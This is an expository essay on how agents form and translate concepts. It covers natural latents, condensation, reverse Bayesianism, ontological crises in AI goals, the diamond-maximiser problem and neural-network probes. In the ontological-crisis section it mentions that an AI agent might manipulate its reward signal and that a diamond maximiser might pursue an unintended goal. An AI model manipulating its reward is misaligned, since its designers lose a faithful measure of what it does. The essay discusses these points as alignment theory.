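The limit for the regional weather is 0.60 bits, which is a poor guarantee for a variable with only 1 bit of entropy. The limit is much tighter for larger observables. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same again. Either batch nearly determines which was more common in the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so it must determine Carol's note to within about 0.12 bits.

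*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" as low remaining entropy, and leaves open whether this implies that some function gives the right answer with high probability. It does, because by a standard inequality the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the remaining entropy in bits. Someone who knew the bias of Carol's coin could therefore guess her note and be wrong at most 6% of the time.

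More tosses change the bent coin example in the same way. When each observable is a single toss, b is far from redundant. But if each observable is a batch of 100 tosses, heads will usually outnumber tails by about 50, or the reverse, so either batch gives odds of roughly 3^50 to 1 on which way the coin is biased. The bias is now nearly a natural latent. An agent like the copying model, which stores one whole batch as its latent variable, can work out the bias from that batch. The two agents' concepts failed to translate before because two single tosses share too little information to determine a concept of bias.

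Temperature is a natural latent for much the same reason. A small chunk of a gas at equilibrium contains so many molecules that measuring any one chunk gives the temperature of the whole gas. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in another chunk some distance away.

A further difficulty is that the regional weather isn't a function of the newspapers, since someone who had read both would still be uncertain about it. A weaker test of redundancy requires only that, once someone has read one paper, the other adds little information about the latent variable. The regional weather fails this test by 0.17 bits, which is how much each paper adds once the other has been read. If a variable does well on the weaker test, must there also be a variable computed from the observables that does well on the strict one?

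In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one must too, with total errors at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. A year later, in *Redux*, Lorell (2026) used language models to prove the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but with a factor of 1,771 instead of nine. Commenters soon reduced the factor to 96, extended the result to any number of observables, and showed that the factor can't be lower than 1.948.

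For the two towns the ratio is much smaller. A comment under *Redux* by the AI model Claude Opus 5 shows that any variable computed from two such bits, other than a constant, has redundancy errors that total at least 0.47 bits. Easton's weather reaches this minimum with no mediation error, while the regional weather has a total error of 0.34 bits on the gentler test. In general, though, a bound with a factor of 96 is of little practical use, because it could allow a total error of 0.01 bits to become nearly a whole bit. The 2025 post explained why the question matters for finding natural latents in real data. A researcher can fairly easily search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and by the theorem such a triple points to something that can be computed from the observables.

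### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that summarises what all the observables share. Most agents need many concepts, some about almost everything and others about only one small part of the world. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with whole systems of latent variables. In a review titled *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk.

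Visitors come to the desk with one or more questions from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, and each notebook has tags showing which questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The goal is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible, regardless of how much text the desk stores or how hard the clerk has to think.

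Answering the question "What does the Easton paper print?" requires results A and B, and answering the same question about Weston requires A and C. One way to organise the information is to put A in a notebook tagged "Easton" and "Weston", B in a notebook tagged "Easton" and C in a notebook tagged "Weston". Two other ways are to put all three results in one notebook or to keep a separate copy of each paper.

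| Arrangement | Easton only | Weston only | Both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks for A, B and C | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| One undivided record | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| A separate copy of each paper | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Least possible (entropy of the answer) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

The undivided record is perfectly compressed, but a visitor who cares only about Easton has to read Weston's result too. With separate copies, a visitor who wants both papers has to read the national result twice. Only the arrangement with three notebooks lets every visitor read as little as possible.

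Correct tags matter as much as correct contents. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) describes three words that share a topic, either animals or tools, with two possible words for each topic. The topic is 1 bit, and so is the choice of each word within it. If the topic's notebook has tags only for words 2 and 3, the notebook for word 1 must also record the topic. A visitor who asks about words 1 and 2 must then read 4 bits to get 3 bits of information, because the topic is recorded twice.

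Eisenstat states the theory in terms of random variables. For each set S of questions there is a latent variable Y_S, the contents of the notebook whose tags are S, and many of these may be empty. The notebooks tagged with a question must together be enough to answer it. The simple score for a set of questions Q adds up the entropies of the notebooks that the clerk fetches:

Σ H(Y_S), over every S that overlaps Q.

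This score slightly penalises good arrangements. Anyone who fetches a notebook on fluid mechanics also fetches the more general one on differential equations, so the specialised notebook can omit what the general one covers and be shorter. Eisenstat's conditioned score therefore replaces H(Y_S) with the entropy of Y_S given all the notebooks whose tags include everything in S and more. Neither score can be lower than the entropy of the answers. A system of latent variables is a perfect condensation if its conditioned score equals that entropy for every set of questions.

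By the agreement theorem, two perfect condensations of the same questions must match. For any set of tags S, the collection of notebooks whose tags include all of S in one system determines the corresponding collection in the other, and vice versa.

The individual notebooks need not match one by one. Instead of B, Bob could write down 0 if Easton's club and the national team had the same result and 1 if their results differed. This new bit is independent of A and C, and anyone who also has A can work out B from it, so Bob still needs 2, 2 and 3 bits. But neither B nor Bob's bit can be worked out from the other alone. Alice thinks of Easton's club as winning or losing, while Bob thinks of it as matching the national result or not, and they can translate between these concepts only if they also use A. Concepts do seem to work this way, since many words make sense only to someone who already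 has more general ones.

The theorem covers more of an agent's ontology than the theorem about natural latents does. If Alice and Bob both condense perfectly, what they record about Easton's club can be translated, even though the two papers don't share it. Condensations close to the minimum agree approximately, but information can leak between notebooks with similar tags, so the match is less exact.

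### How the two theories are related

With two observables, the scores of condensation turn out to be the errors of a natural latent in another form. Put any latent variable Λ in the notebook with both tags, and put whatever else is needed to reconstruct each observable in a notebook of its own. A visitor who asks about X₁ pays

H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) = H(X₁) + H(Λ | X₁).

The answer itself contains H(X₁) bits. The rest of the cost, H(Λ | X₁), is exactly the redundancy error. A visitor who asks about both observables pays

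H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) + H(X₂ | Λ) = H(X₁, X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ | X₁, X₂).

Here the surplus is the mediation error plus any uncertainty about Λ that remains after reading both observables. That uncertainty is zero if Λ is redundant. The arrangement is therefore a perfect condensation if and only if Λ is a natural latent.

For the two towns, the formulas give the number of surplus bits for each way of recording the weather. A desk that files Easton's weather under both tags gives Weston visitors 0.47 bits more than they need. One that files nothing under both tags gives people who ask about both towns 0.53 bits more than they need. A desk that files the regional weather gives everyone a small surplus, 0.30 bits for either town and 0.13 for both.

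With more than two observables, condensation is more general than natural latents. Suppose a third paper prints the national result but not a regional cup result that the other two print. The cup result isn't a natural latent over all three papers, because a reader of the third paper can't work it out. A perfect condensation gives it a notebook with two tags. Together, all the notebooks with more than one tag form a natural latent in a weaker sense. It mediates between the papers, and a reader missing any one paper can still work it out from the rest. Conversely, a natural latent over any number of observables gives a condensation with a single shared notebook, so the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

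According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach assumes too strongly that there is a single correct way to describe the world, and is looking for something that different agents can share without any description being the right one. Demski also points out that this difference doesn't appear in the mathematics. Where a perfect condensation exists, there is a correct set of latent variables up to translation.

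### Form and ease of use

All three arrangements of the sports results contain the same 3 bits, and each has the same mutual information with the newspapers. They differ in how the information is divided up, and therefore in how much a clerk must read to answer a particular question. In ordinary information theory, the only reason to prefer one arrangement to another is total length, so scrambling everything into one short, unreadable code would be acceptable. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) calls the property that condensation rewards "local relevance", meaning that typical questions can be answered by retrieving small parts of what is stored.

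This gives an agent a reason to have one ontology rather than another with the same content. If an agent often needs to answer several questions at once, and everything it retrieves uses resources, it should keep a separate variable for the information that each distinct group of questions has in common. The object robot's entry for the ball is such a variable, because it helps the robot work out where red will appear next, whether something is blocking the way, and how many toys are in the room.

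However, condensation measures how much an agent has to fetch, and as Demski acknowledges, it leaves out how much computing the agent has to do. A notebook whose contents would take a century to decode gets the same score as one in plain English. Xu and colleagues' usable information accounts for limits on computing but leaves out how much evidence the observer has to fetch. A full account of what a stored representation lets an agent know would need to include both fetching and computing.

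The rule for fetching notebooks is also rather artificial, and the theorem depends on it. If nobody ever asked about both papers at once, separate copies would be as good as the three notebooks, and there would be no reason to recognise the national result as one thing. Demski considers having the clerk follow instructions in a master notebook about what to fetch. The best strategy would then be to write out a separate compressed answer for every question, which again removes shared concepts. Penalising storage as well as retrieval would bring them back, because it would no longer be worth writing out common contents many times. Nobody has yet proved an agreement theorem for this more realistic setup.

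### What the agents must already share

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the two observables, though they may disagree about everything else. Suppose Bob mistakenly thinks that the two papers report on different national teams whose results are unrelated. In his model the papers are independent, so a constant mediates between them. A constant does not determine A, so Alice's concept of the national result has no counterpart in Bob's latent variable, even though A is a natural latent in her model. The assumption also fits poorly with a case that a theory of concepts should cover. Daniel C points out that people's predictions changed when chemists discovered that water is H₂O, yet we want to say that their concept of water stayed the same.

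The agents must also divide what they observe in the same way. Suppose Bob cuts up both newspapers and sorts the cuttings into a pile of national results and a pile of club results. Only the grouping has changed, but the pile (A, A) is independent of the pile (B, C), so Alice's latent is no longer natural and the only natural latent over the two piles is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind observables separated in space or time, where agents seem more likely to agree on a division, but even then the size of the pieces matters. They note that 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias give a much better guarantee when treated as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observables.

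Eisenstat avoids the word "observables" and speaks of "given variables", which Demski suggests reading as questions of interest. A division of experience into variables is already a conceptual scheme, so an agent that has one is not starting from nothing. Calling the variables "given" is more honest, but the assumption is just as strong. Both theories show how agreement on some variables extends to others, but not how two agents with no variables in common could begin to agree. Quine's linguist has the same difficulty with "the same gavagai", and makes most early progress by assuming that the speakers divide up the scene in familiar ways.

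Even if two agents agree fully on the variables and their probabilities, there may be no condensation for the theorems to apply to. In the one-time pad, for example, the location, key and record bits are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. In a perfect condensation, the answer to a question determines everything in the notebooks fetched for it. The contents of a notebook tagged with two of the bits would therefore have to be a function of each bit alone, and because the bits are independent, that function could only be a constant. Each bit then needs its own notebook, so the notebooks hold 3 bits in total, although the joint entropy of the three bits is only 2. Demski notes that distributions of this sort can't be condensed even approximately.

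*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the theory to cover more cases. In an "almost perfect" condensation, each latent variable can be worked out from a large enough share of the given variables it contributes to, instead of from any one of them. For example, suppose each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice from a collection of loaded dice. A single sum gives little information about either die, but a die that takes part in many sums can be identified from most of them. If no two shared latent variables have nearly the same tags, any two almost perfect condensations match one to one. Without that condition, each latent variable in one condensation can still be worked out from a small set of those in the other.

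This looser kind of matching may be the best that is possible in most real cases. Eisenstat considers a point that moves at random along a line. One agent might summarise its path by where it was halfway through, then by where it was halfway through each half, and so on. Another agent might do the same with different dividing times. None of the second agent's variables corresponds exactly to the first agent's halfway position, but a few from nearby times give a good estimate of it. Visual scenes are harder still. A latent variable for the rough shape of a tree should be recoverable without looking at any particular branch, but if the branches are nearly as large as the tree, the evidence for the tree's shape overlaps with the evidence for the branches. Eisenstat says the theory still needs examples that are less artificial.

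Kirchner sought evidence in short stretches of text, using several methods to extract candidate variables from the internal activity of two small language models. The experiment calculated how many bits each set of variables would save compared with storing every word separately. On 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, the best method consistently saved bits. Its most useful variable indicated whether the story began "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about all eight words at once. On random stretches of text from the web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of separate storage.

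Kirchner doesn't conclude that ordinary text has no shared concepts. The given variables in these tests were word positions, and in a random stretch of text little connects the fourth position with the seventh. Dividing the text into phrases and clauses might have given a different result. The experiment therefore supports the point about dividing observations more than it supports either theory. Kirchner also didn't test the agreement theorem, which would mean checking whether two separately obtained, well-scoring sets of variables match.

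*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) gives another way to show that a hidden variable is recoverable. It assumes that the data come in classes and that different classes involve different hidden concepts. If the classes vary enough, the concepts can be identified without assuming what kind of concepts they are or how they produce the data. If they don't, comparing particular classes can still identify some of the concepts. This result depends on variety in the data, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's depends on the same information appearing in several places. In both cases, whether two agents' concepts can be translated depends at least as much on the world they observe as on the agents.

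### Agents with different bodies

A robot with a camera and a robot with a microphone have different observables, so they can't directly satisfy the assumption that they agree on predictions. In *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, Mastrogiovanni (2026) asks how much of their representations two such agents must share to work together, which depends on the task.

In the paper's example, an object moves at a steady speed towards a point where two robots are to deal with it. One robot estimates the object's distance and speed. The other, observing at a different moment, directly estimates how long the object will take to arrive. Suppose that at time zero the first robot estimates that the object is 6 metres away and moving at 0.5 metres per second, so it expects the object at 12 seconds. At 4 seconds the second robot estimates that 8 seconds remain, so it also expects the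 object at 12 seconds. Each robot can convert its own estimate into an arrival time, but the only comparison they can make is the difference between the two times, which here is zero.

That comparison can't detect an error both robots make. If the object will arrive at 15 seconds, both predictions are 3 seconds too early, but they still agree. This doesn't matter if the robots only need to move at the same time, but if they need to catch the object, both will fail.

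Mastrogiovanni states the general condition in terms of sets. Let q be the robots' actual pair of estimates, Ω(q) the set of all pairs that the available comparison can't distinguish from q, and [q] the set of all pairs that would serve the task in the same way. The robots have enough in common if

Ω(q) ⊆ [q],

so that whatever the comparison leaves open makes no difference to the task. For moving together the condition holds. For catching the object it fails, and the robots need an "anchor", a further piece of information from their dealings with the world, such as the moment when the object passes a landmark. Mastrogiovanni proves a lower bound on the number of independent anchors, each a single number. It is the number of independent ways in which the estimates could change that the comparison would miss but the task would not. Catching the object needs exactly one anchor and moving together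 needs none, although the robots, their senses and their estimates are the same in both cases.

This standard is less demanding than translating one agent's latent variables into another's, and for many purposes it is better. Alice and Bob could share a bet on the national team while thinking about Easton's club in ways that neither could explain to the other. But the standard assumes what natural latents and condensation try to derive. Mastrogiovanni supplies the formulas that convert a distance and a speed, or a remaining time, into an arrival time, but two robots that had never worked together would first have to discover that their estimates concerned the same event.

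## What happens when an agent's concepts change

When an agent changes its concepts, its existing beliefs and goals still use the old ones, so it has to work out how to translate them into the new ones. How much of its knowledge survives depends on the kind of change.

### Splitting, adding and replacing

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone deciding whether to visit a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She thinks that tonight's film is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Then she realises that her enjoyment will also depend on whether the language is easy or difficult, so each of the four splits into two. She might instead realise that the film could be a drama. This adds a French drama and a German one, neither of which was part of any old possibility.

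An agent that splits a concept keeps its old knowledge. If the chemist of 1800 had learned about isotopes, she would still have known that her sample was diamond, because a diamond of either isotope is a diamond. But an agent can lose apparent knowledge when it adds a possibility. Once the sorting machine's list of minerals includes moissanite, scratching glass is no longer enough to show that a sample is diamond, even if every sample so far has been diamond.

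A change can also replace the whole scheme, so that the old states are neither groups of new states nor part of a longer list. In a small example, the agent learns that the corridor has five places instead of four, and neither of the two old middle places is identical to any one of the three new ones. The agent then keeps only the old knowledge that some translation into the new scheme preserves.

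### Reverse Bayesianism

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, and has never thought of hail. When it does think of hail, Bayes' rule can't tell it what to believe. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the agent should keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If it gives hail 0.1, it has 0.9 left to divide in the old ratio of 3 to 2:

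rain: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54  
dry: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36  
hail: 0.1

If the agent later rules out hail, Bayes' rule divides 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9, which restores the original 0.6 and 0.4. The proposal is therefore ordinary updating in reverse. When a possibility splits, the parts share its old probability, so light rain and heavy rain together would still get 0.6.

The economists Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences between bets. Suppose one ticket pays 2 units if it rains and another pays 3 if it stays dry. Each is worth 1.2 on average, so the agent has no preference between them. Neither pays anything if it hails. Karni and Vierø assume that becoming aware of hail doesn't change the agent's attitude to risk, or its preference between two bets that pay the same amount if it hails. The agent must therefore still value the tickets equally, so 2 × p(rain) = 3 × p(dry), and the ratio of p(rain)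 to p(dry) is still 3 to 2.

In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies the result of every available action. Two actions with two possible results each give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third possible result increases the number to 3² = 9, including the original four. Discovering a third action instead gives 2³ = 8 states and splits each original state in two. They also apply the rule to possibilities that an agent could already describe but had given a probability of zero. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but didn't think that one could lead to the other.

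The rule doesn't determine how much probability hail should get. An agent that gave it 0.4, leaving 0.36 for rain and 0.24 for dry weather, would also comply. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't specify where an agent's initial probabilities come from either. The comparison is fair, but a Bayesian chooses initial probabilities once, whereas this agent must choose again after every discovery.

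An agent could instead set some probability aside for surprises. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper 2025) gives the example of an agent drawing balls from an urn, who expects red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/4 and some new colour with probability 1/4. After drawing a green ball, the agent might divide the last 1/4 into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for colours it still hasn't seen, and keep the probabilities of red and blue unchanged. Adding a possibility then means splitting "something else". According to *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson), all growth in awareness is refinement of this sort, and ordinary Bayesianism can accommodate it.

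This helps only agents that suspect their list is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) contrasts such agents with ones that remain certain the truth is among their current causal models, no matter how often observations have forced them to abandon earlier models. Even a cautious agent has trouble learning about "something else", because that hypothesis doesn't make the definite predictions which Bayes' rule needs.

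### When a discovery is evidence

A more serious objection is that thinking of a new possibility can itself give an agent reason to reconsider the old ones. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely compared with a warm friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of these two old possibilities has reasonably changed.

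Splitting can have the same effect. Suppose the cinema-goer believes that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and that thrillers tend to use easy language. Once she considers how difficult the film's language might be, she expects it to be easy, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

A defender could divide each episode into two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps its ratios, then revises them on evidence. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that could count as new evidence. They seem right, since all that happens in the cinema example is that a thought occurs to someone.

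*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) presents two cases that are even harder for the rule. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each of being the singer. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the landlord must remain as likely as Bob and also as likely as "the singer is a tenant", the new person gets a probability of zero. A more sensible response might be to give each of the three people 1/3, which raises the probability of "the singer is a tenant" to 2/3.

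Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give 0.5 to heads, and 0.5 to both "tails" and "lion". You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give Stonehenge 0.1, heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.4. Heads stays as probable as "tails" and becomes more probable than the lion, whereas in the flat example the landlord stayed as probable as Bob and became less probable than "a tenant". The results differ because you know that the coin is fair. But the two cases have the same form, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities and the logical relations between possibilities can get both right.

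Mahtani concludes that a theory must consider an agent's dispositions towards propositions the agent has not yet thought of. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies by separating two steps, revising an agent's set of possibilities and extending its beliefs to the new set. He argues that the first step needs its own theory before anyone can state a rule for the second. The flat example supports this, because one has to decide whether the old possibility was "Bob" or "a tenant" before asking which ratio to keep.

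Karni later generalised the rule with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) so that a discovery can rule out some of the old states. Somebody else may also raise the new possibility for their own purposes, as an insurance salesman might mention hail. For such cases, *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) keeps the old ratios only among possibilities that the listener can't rule out after considering the speaker's incentives.

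Schipper asks why an agent should trust its old ratios when it has just discovered that the list of possibilities behind them was defective. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a set of probabilities that makes rain and dry weather equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes rain twice as likely. It acts on whichever set it trusts most. It then thinks of wind, and finds ten equally plausible ways to extend the first set to cover wind, but only one way to extend the second. Each extension of the first set now has 9% of its confidence and the extension of the second has 10%, so the agent switches to the second and considers rain twice as likely as dry weather. This example depends on the agent using only the set it trusts most, because an agent that averaged over all the sets would give rain about 52% both before and after.

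Keeping the old ratios is therefore a sensible default for an agent that sees no connection between the discovery and its old possibilities. The hail example may meet this condition, but the surprise party example doesn't.

### Goals stated in a discarded model

An agent's goals, like its beliefs, can depend on a particular set of concepts. An agent has an ontological crisis when its goals use concepts that its new world model doesn't contain. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a person whose aims came from faith in God and who then loses that faith.

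In the 2011 paper that introduced the corridor, de Blanc explains that an agent is at risk if its utility function is defined on the states of its model and it can replace that model. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. For example, an agent that understands classical physics might aim to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

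AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only the rewards it receives, and its possible inputs stay the same whatever it believes about the world. But de Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. An agent that could never change its model would also avoid the problem, but it wouldn't be very powerful.

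His solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one, and then apply the old utility function. The translation φ gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state. A second translation ψ goes from old states to new ones. Both should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states, and if the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly. To judge a pair of translations, one checks whether each model can stand in for the other:

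1. Start in a new state and use φ to convert it into probabilities for old states.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Convert the result back with ψ, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, starting from an old state.
5. Check that translated states also lead to the right observations.

Let Tˣ be a model's matrix of transition probabilities for action x, and A its matrix of observation probabilities, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The best translations make the following total as small as possible:

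Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all starting states. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero if they match and large if q gives little probability to something that p makes likely.

In the corridor, the agent can move left or right, and its goal is to stand at the right end. When it discovers the fifth place, the natural response is to go to the new right end. De Blanc allows that, with some stretching, one might instead choose the place next to it, because the corridor is longer than expected. He searched for good translations by starting from random values and improving them in small steps. Different runs could get stuck at different answers, and the best of ten gave the following φ.

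| New place | Old left end | Old second place | Old third place | Old right end | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end. If it had instead wanted to stand in the old third place, the fourth place would now be worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

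The translation also inevitably loses some information, because five places have to pass through four. If the agent steps right from the middle, the new model predicts that it will certainly be in the fourth place. Going through the old model and back gives the fourth place a probability of only 36%, and the right end 50%. The round trip from new to old and back returns the middle place to itself with a probability of only 27.6%, although de Blanc describes this trip as close to leaving every state where it was.

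De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and admits that it would take too much computation for large models. It applies only to models with finitely many states and an unchanged set of actions and observations. He leaves open how to handle new sensors, time steps of different lengths, continuous models and models with more internal structure. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their own ontologies change. In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remained open. Another asked why he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution is treated as the true one.

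A deeper limitation is that the method is based only on how states behave. Suppose a sealed box contains either a red or a blue marble, and the colour affects nothing the agent can do or see. If the agent's goal is for the marble to be red, a translation that swaps the colours gets the same score as one that preserves them.

### The diamond maximiser

One might hope to avoid these difficulties by choosing a goal with a precise physical definition. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, poses the problem of specifying a program that, run on an impossibly large computer, would make as much diamond as physically possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The goal is deliberately simple, to separate this problem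 from the complexity of human values.

Even so, two things can go wrong, which Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* calls unknown substrate and unknown representation. The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since protons contain quarks and quarks might contain something else. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model.

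*Ontology identification* illustrates the first problem with an example in which programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent represents each carbon atom as a type-6 token followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, and its utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four atoms. When the agent discovers protons and neutrons, the sensible response would be to decide that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. *Ontology identification* calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a formula for it.

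Isotopes show why rebinding involves more than finding a match. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 form the same kinds of bond, and both were type 6 in the old model. A translation like de Blanc's would map both to the old "carbon" and value them equally. But carbon-14 is radioactive and gradually turns into nitrogen, so a diamond made of it doesn't last. The old concept never distinguished the two isotopes, so it doesn't determine whether the original goal included such a diamond, and answering that question means deciding what to value. *Ontology identification* compares it with the question of whether chimpanzees are people, which someone may face after learning that minds consist of parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

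Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, a new theory about what things are made of shouldn't change what anyone values. Similarly, astronomers who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system still had to explain why it appears to rise each morning. If an agent values diamonds, this default works well for ordinary ones, but it doesn't settle the marginal cases that only the new theory reveals.

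An agent could instead look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for things bonded to four similar things. If these methods gave several answers, it could ask its programmers, but it might then have to find the programmers in a model that no longer contained people as basic objects. *Ontology identification* adds that such problems would probably arise long before an agent discovered new physics. A realistic agent would think about a plane in terms of wings for some purposes and atoms for others, and it might change how it represents diamonds just because it found a more efficient way.

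### Agents that never change their ontology

If an agent's initial probabilities and utility function both apply to the same fixed set of hypotheses, the agent never discards its ontology, so one can object that it never has an ontological crisis. Its goal stays well defined whatever it observes.

The version of AIXI that considers only universes of classical atoms can still explain the results of quantum experiments if its hypotheses are flexible enough. It can believe that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its camera. On this hypothesis, the diamonds that people know are only simulated and don't count, so the agent would try to increase the amount of diamond outside the imagined computer. It isn't obvious what it would do as a result. If its hypotheses are less flexible, the agent resembles the bettor that considers only two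 biases for a fair coin. It swings between hypotheses that are all wrong, but its goal still applies to each of them.

The objection is correct for these designs, which include any Bayesian learner with a fixed set of models and a utility for every state in them. It is also correct for one of de Blanc's own suggestions, in which programmers define the utility function on one model and automatically translate it to all the others before they switch the agent on. The translation problem remains, but the designers face it instead of the agent. A well-defined goal may also differ from the one they intended, as with the atomic AIXI, which pursues its goal consistently but fails as a diamond maximiser.

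The objection doesn't apply to an agent that actually replaces its model, or to one that learns its concepts as it goes and ties its goals to them. People are of the second kind, since nobody is born with every concept they will ever use.

### What relativity did to "simultaneous"

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that these cases involve several problems, ranging from simple reductions to models whose concepts have no common measure. The history of physics contains both. Special relativity, for example, kept some terms and changed others.

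According to Newton's mechanics, light shone forward from a moving torch should travel faster than light from a torch at rest. Karni and Vierø use the discovery that it doesn't as an example of an outcome that physicists could describe but had thought impossible. Steele and Stefánsson stress instead that nobody in the nineteenth century had thought of Einstein's theory, and that becoming aware of it and accepting it changed physicists' relative confidence in claims they already understood. Both descriptions seem right, because the claim about the speed of light was old and kept its meaning, but the theory that explained it was new.

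"Simultaneous" did not survive so well. For Newton, two distant events either happen at the same time or they don't. In relativity, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. If one observer finds two events simultaneous, another who moves at speed v along the line between them will put one of them earlier by about

v × x / c²,

where x is the distance between the events, c is the speed of light and v is much smaller than c. Suppose two trains leave stations 1,000 kilometres apart at the same moment. A passenger travelling between them at 100 kilometres per hour would disagree by about 0.3 billionths of a second. The old concept translates almost perfectly here, and a stationmaster who knew that the trains left together still knows it, for any practical purpose.

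The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Two people who pass each other in the street at a relative speed of 1 metre per second, along the line towards it, will disagree by about three days about what is happening there now. An agent whose goal was to have as many living things as possible in both galaxies at every moment would find that "at every moment" no longer had a single meaning. It could choose one observer's definition, but Newton's concept gives no basis for choosing one. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticises discussions of the subject for usually picking examples where, unlike here, people can easily see how they would want to resolve the crisis.

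Einstein's theory of relativity changed how astronomers had to state some of their conclusions, but not what their records meant. A note of what the observatory clock read when a flash of light arrived meant the same after Einstein as before. But "the star exploded at the same moment as the Battle of Hastings" now needs the words "according to an observer moving with the Earth". Earlier astronomers would not have thought to add them, because they assumed that all observers agree on which events are simultaneous.

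## Finding the concepts a neural network uses

Researchers look for a neural network's concepts in its internal activity, because most networks can't explain what their concepts mean, and the explanations that language models give may be wrong. After each layer of processing, this activity is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or the world.

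### Probes

In Harding's test for information, researchers train a probe to predict a property from the network's activity. They must choose the property beforehand and label each input with the property's true value.

The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal play to predict legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played so far, not the rules or the state of the board.

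After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top move was still illegal just 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain its success.

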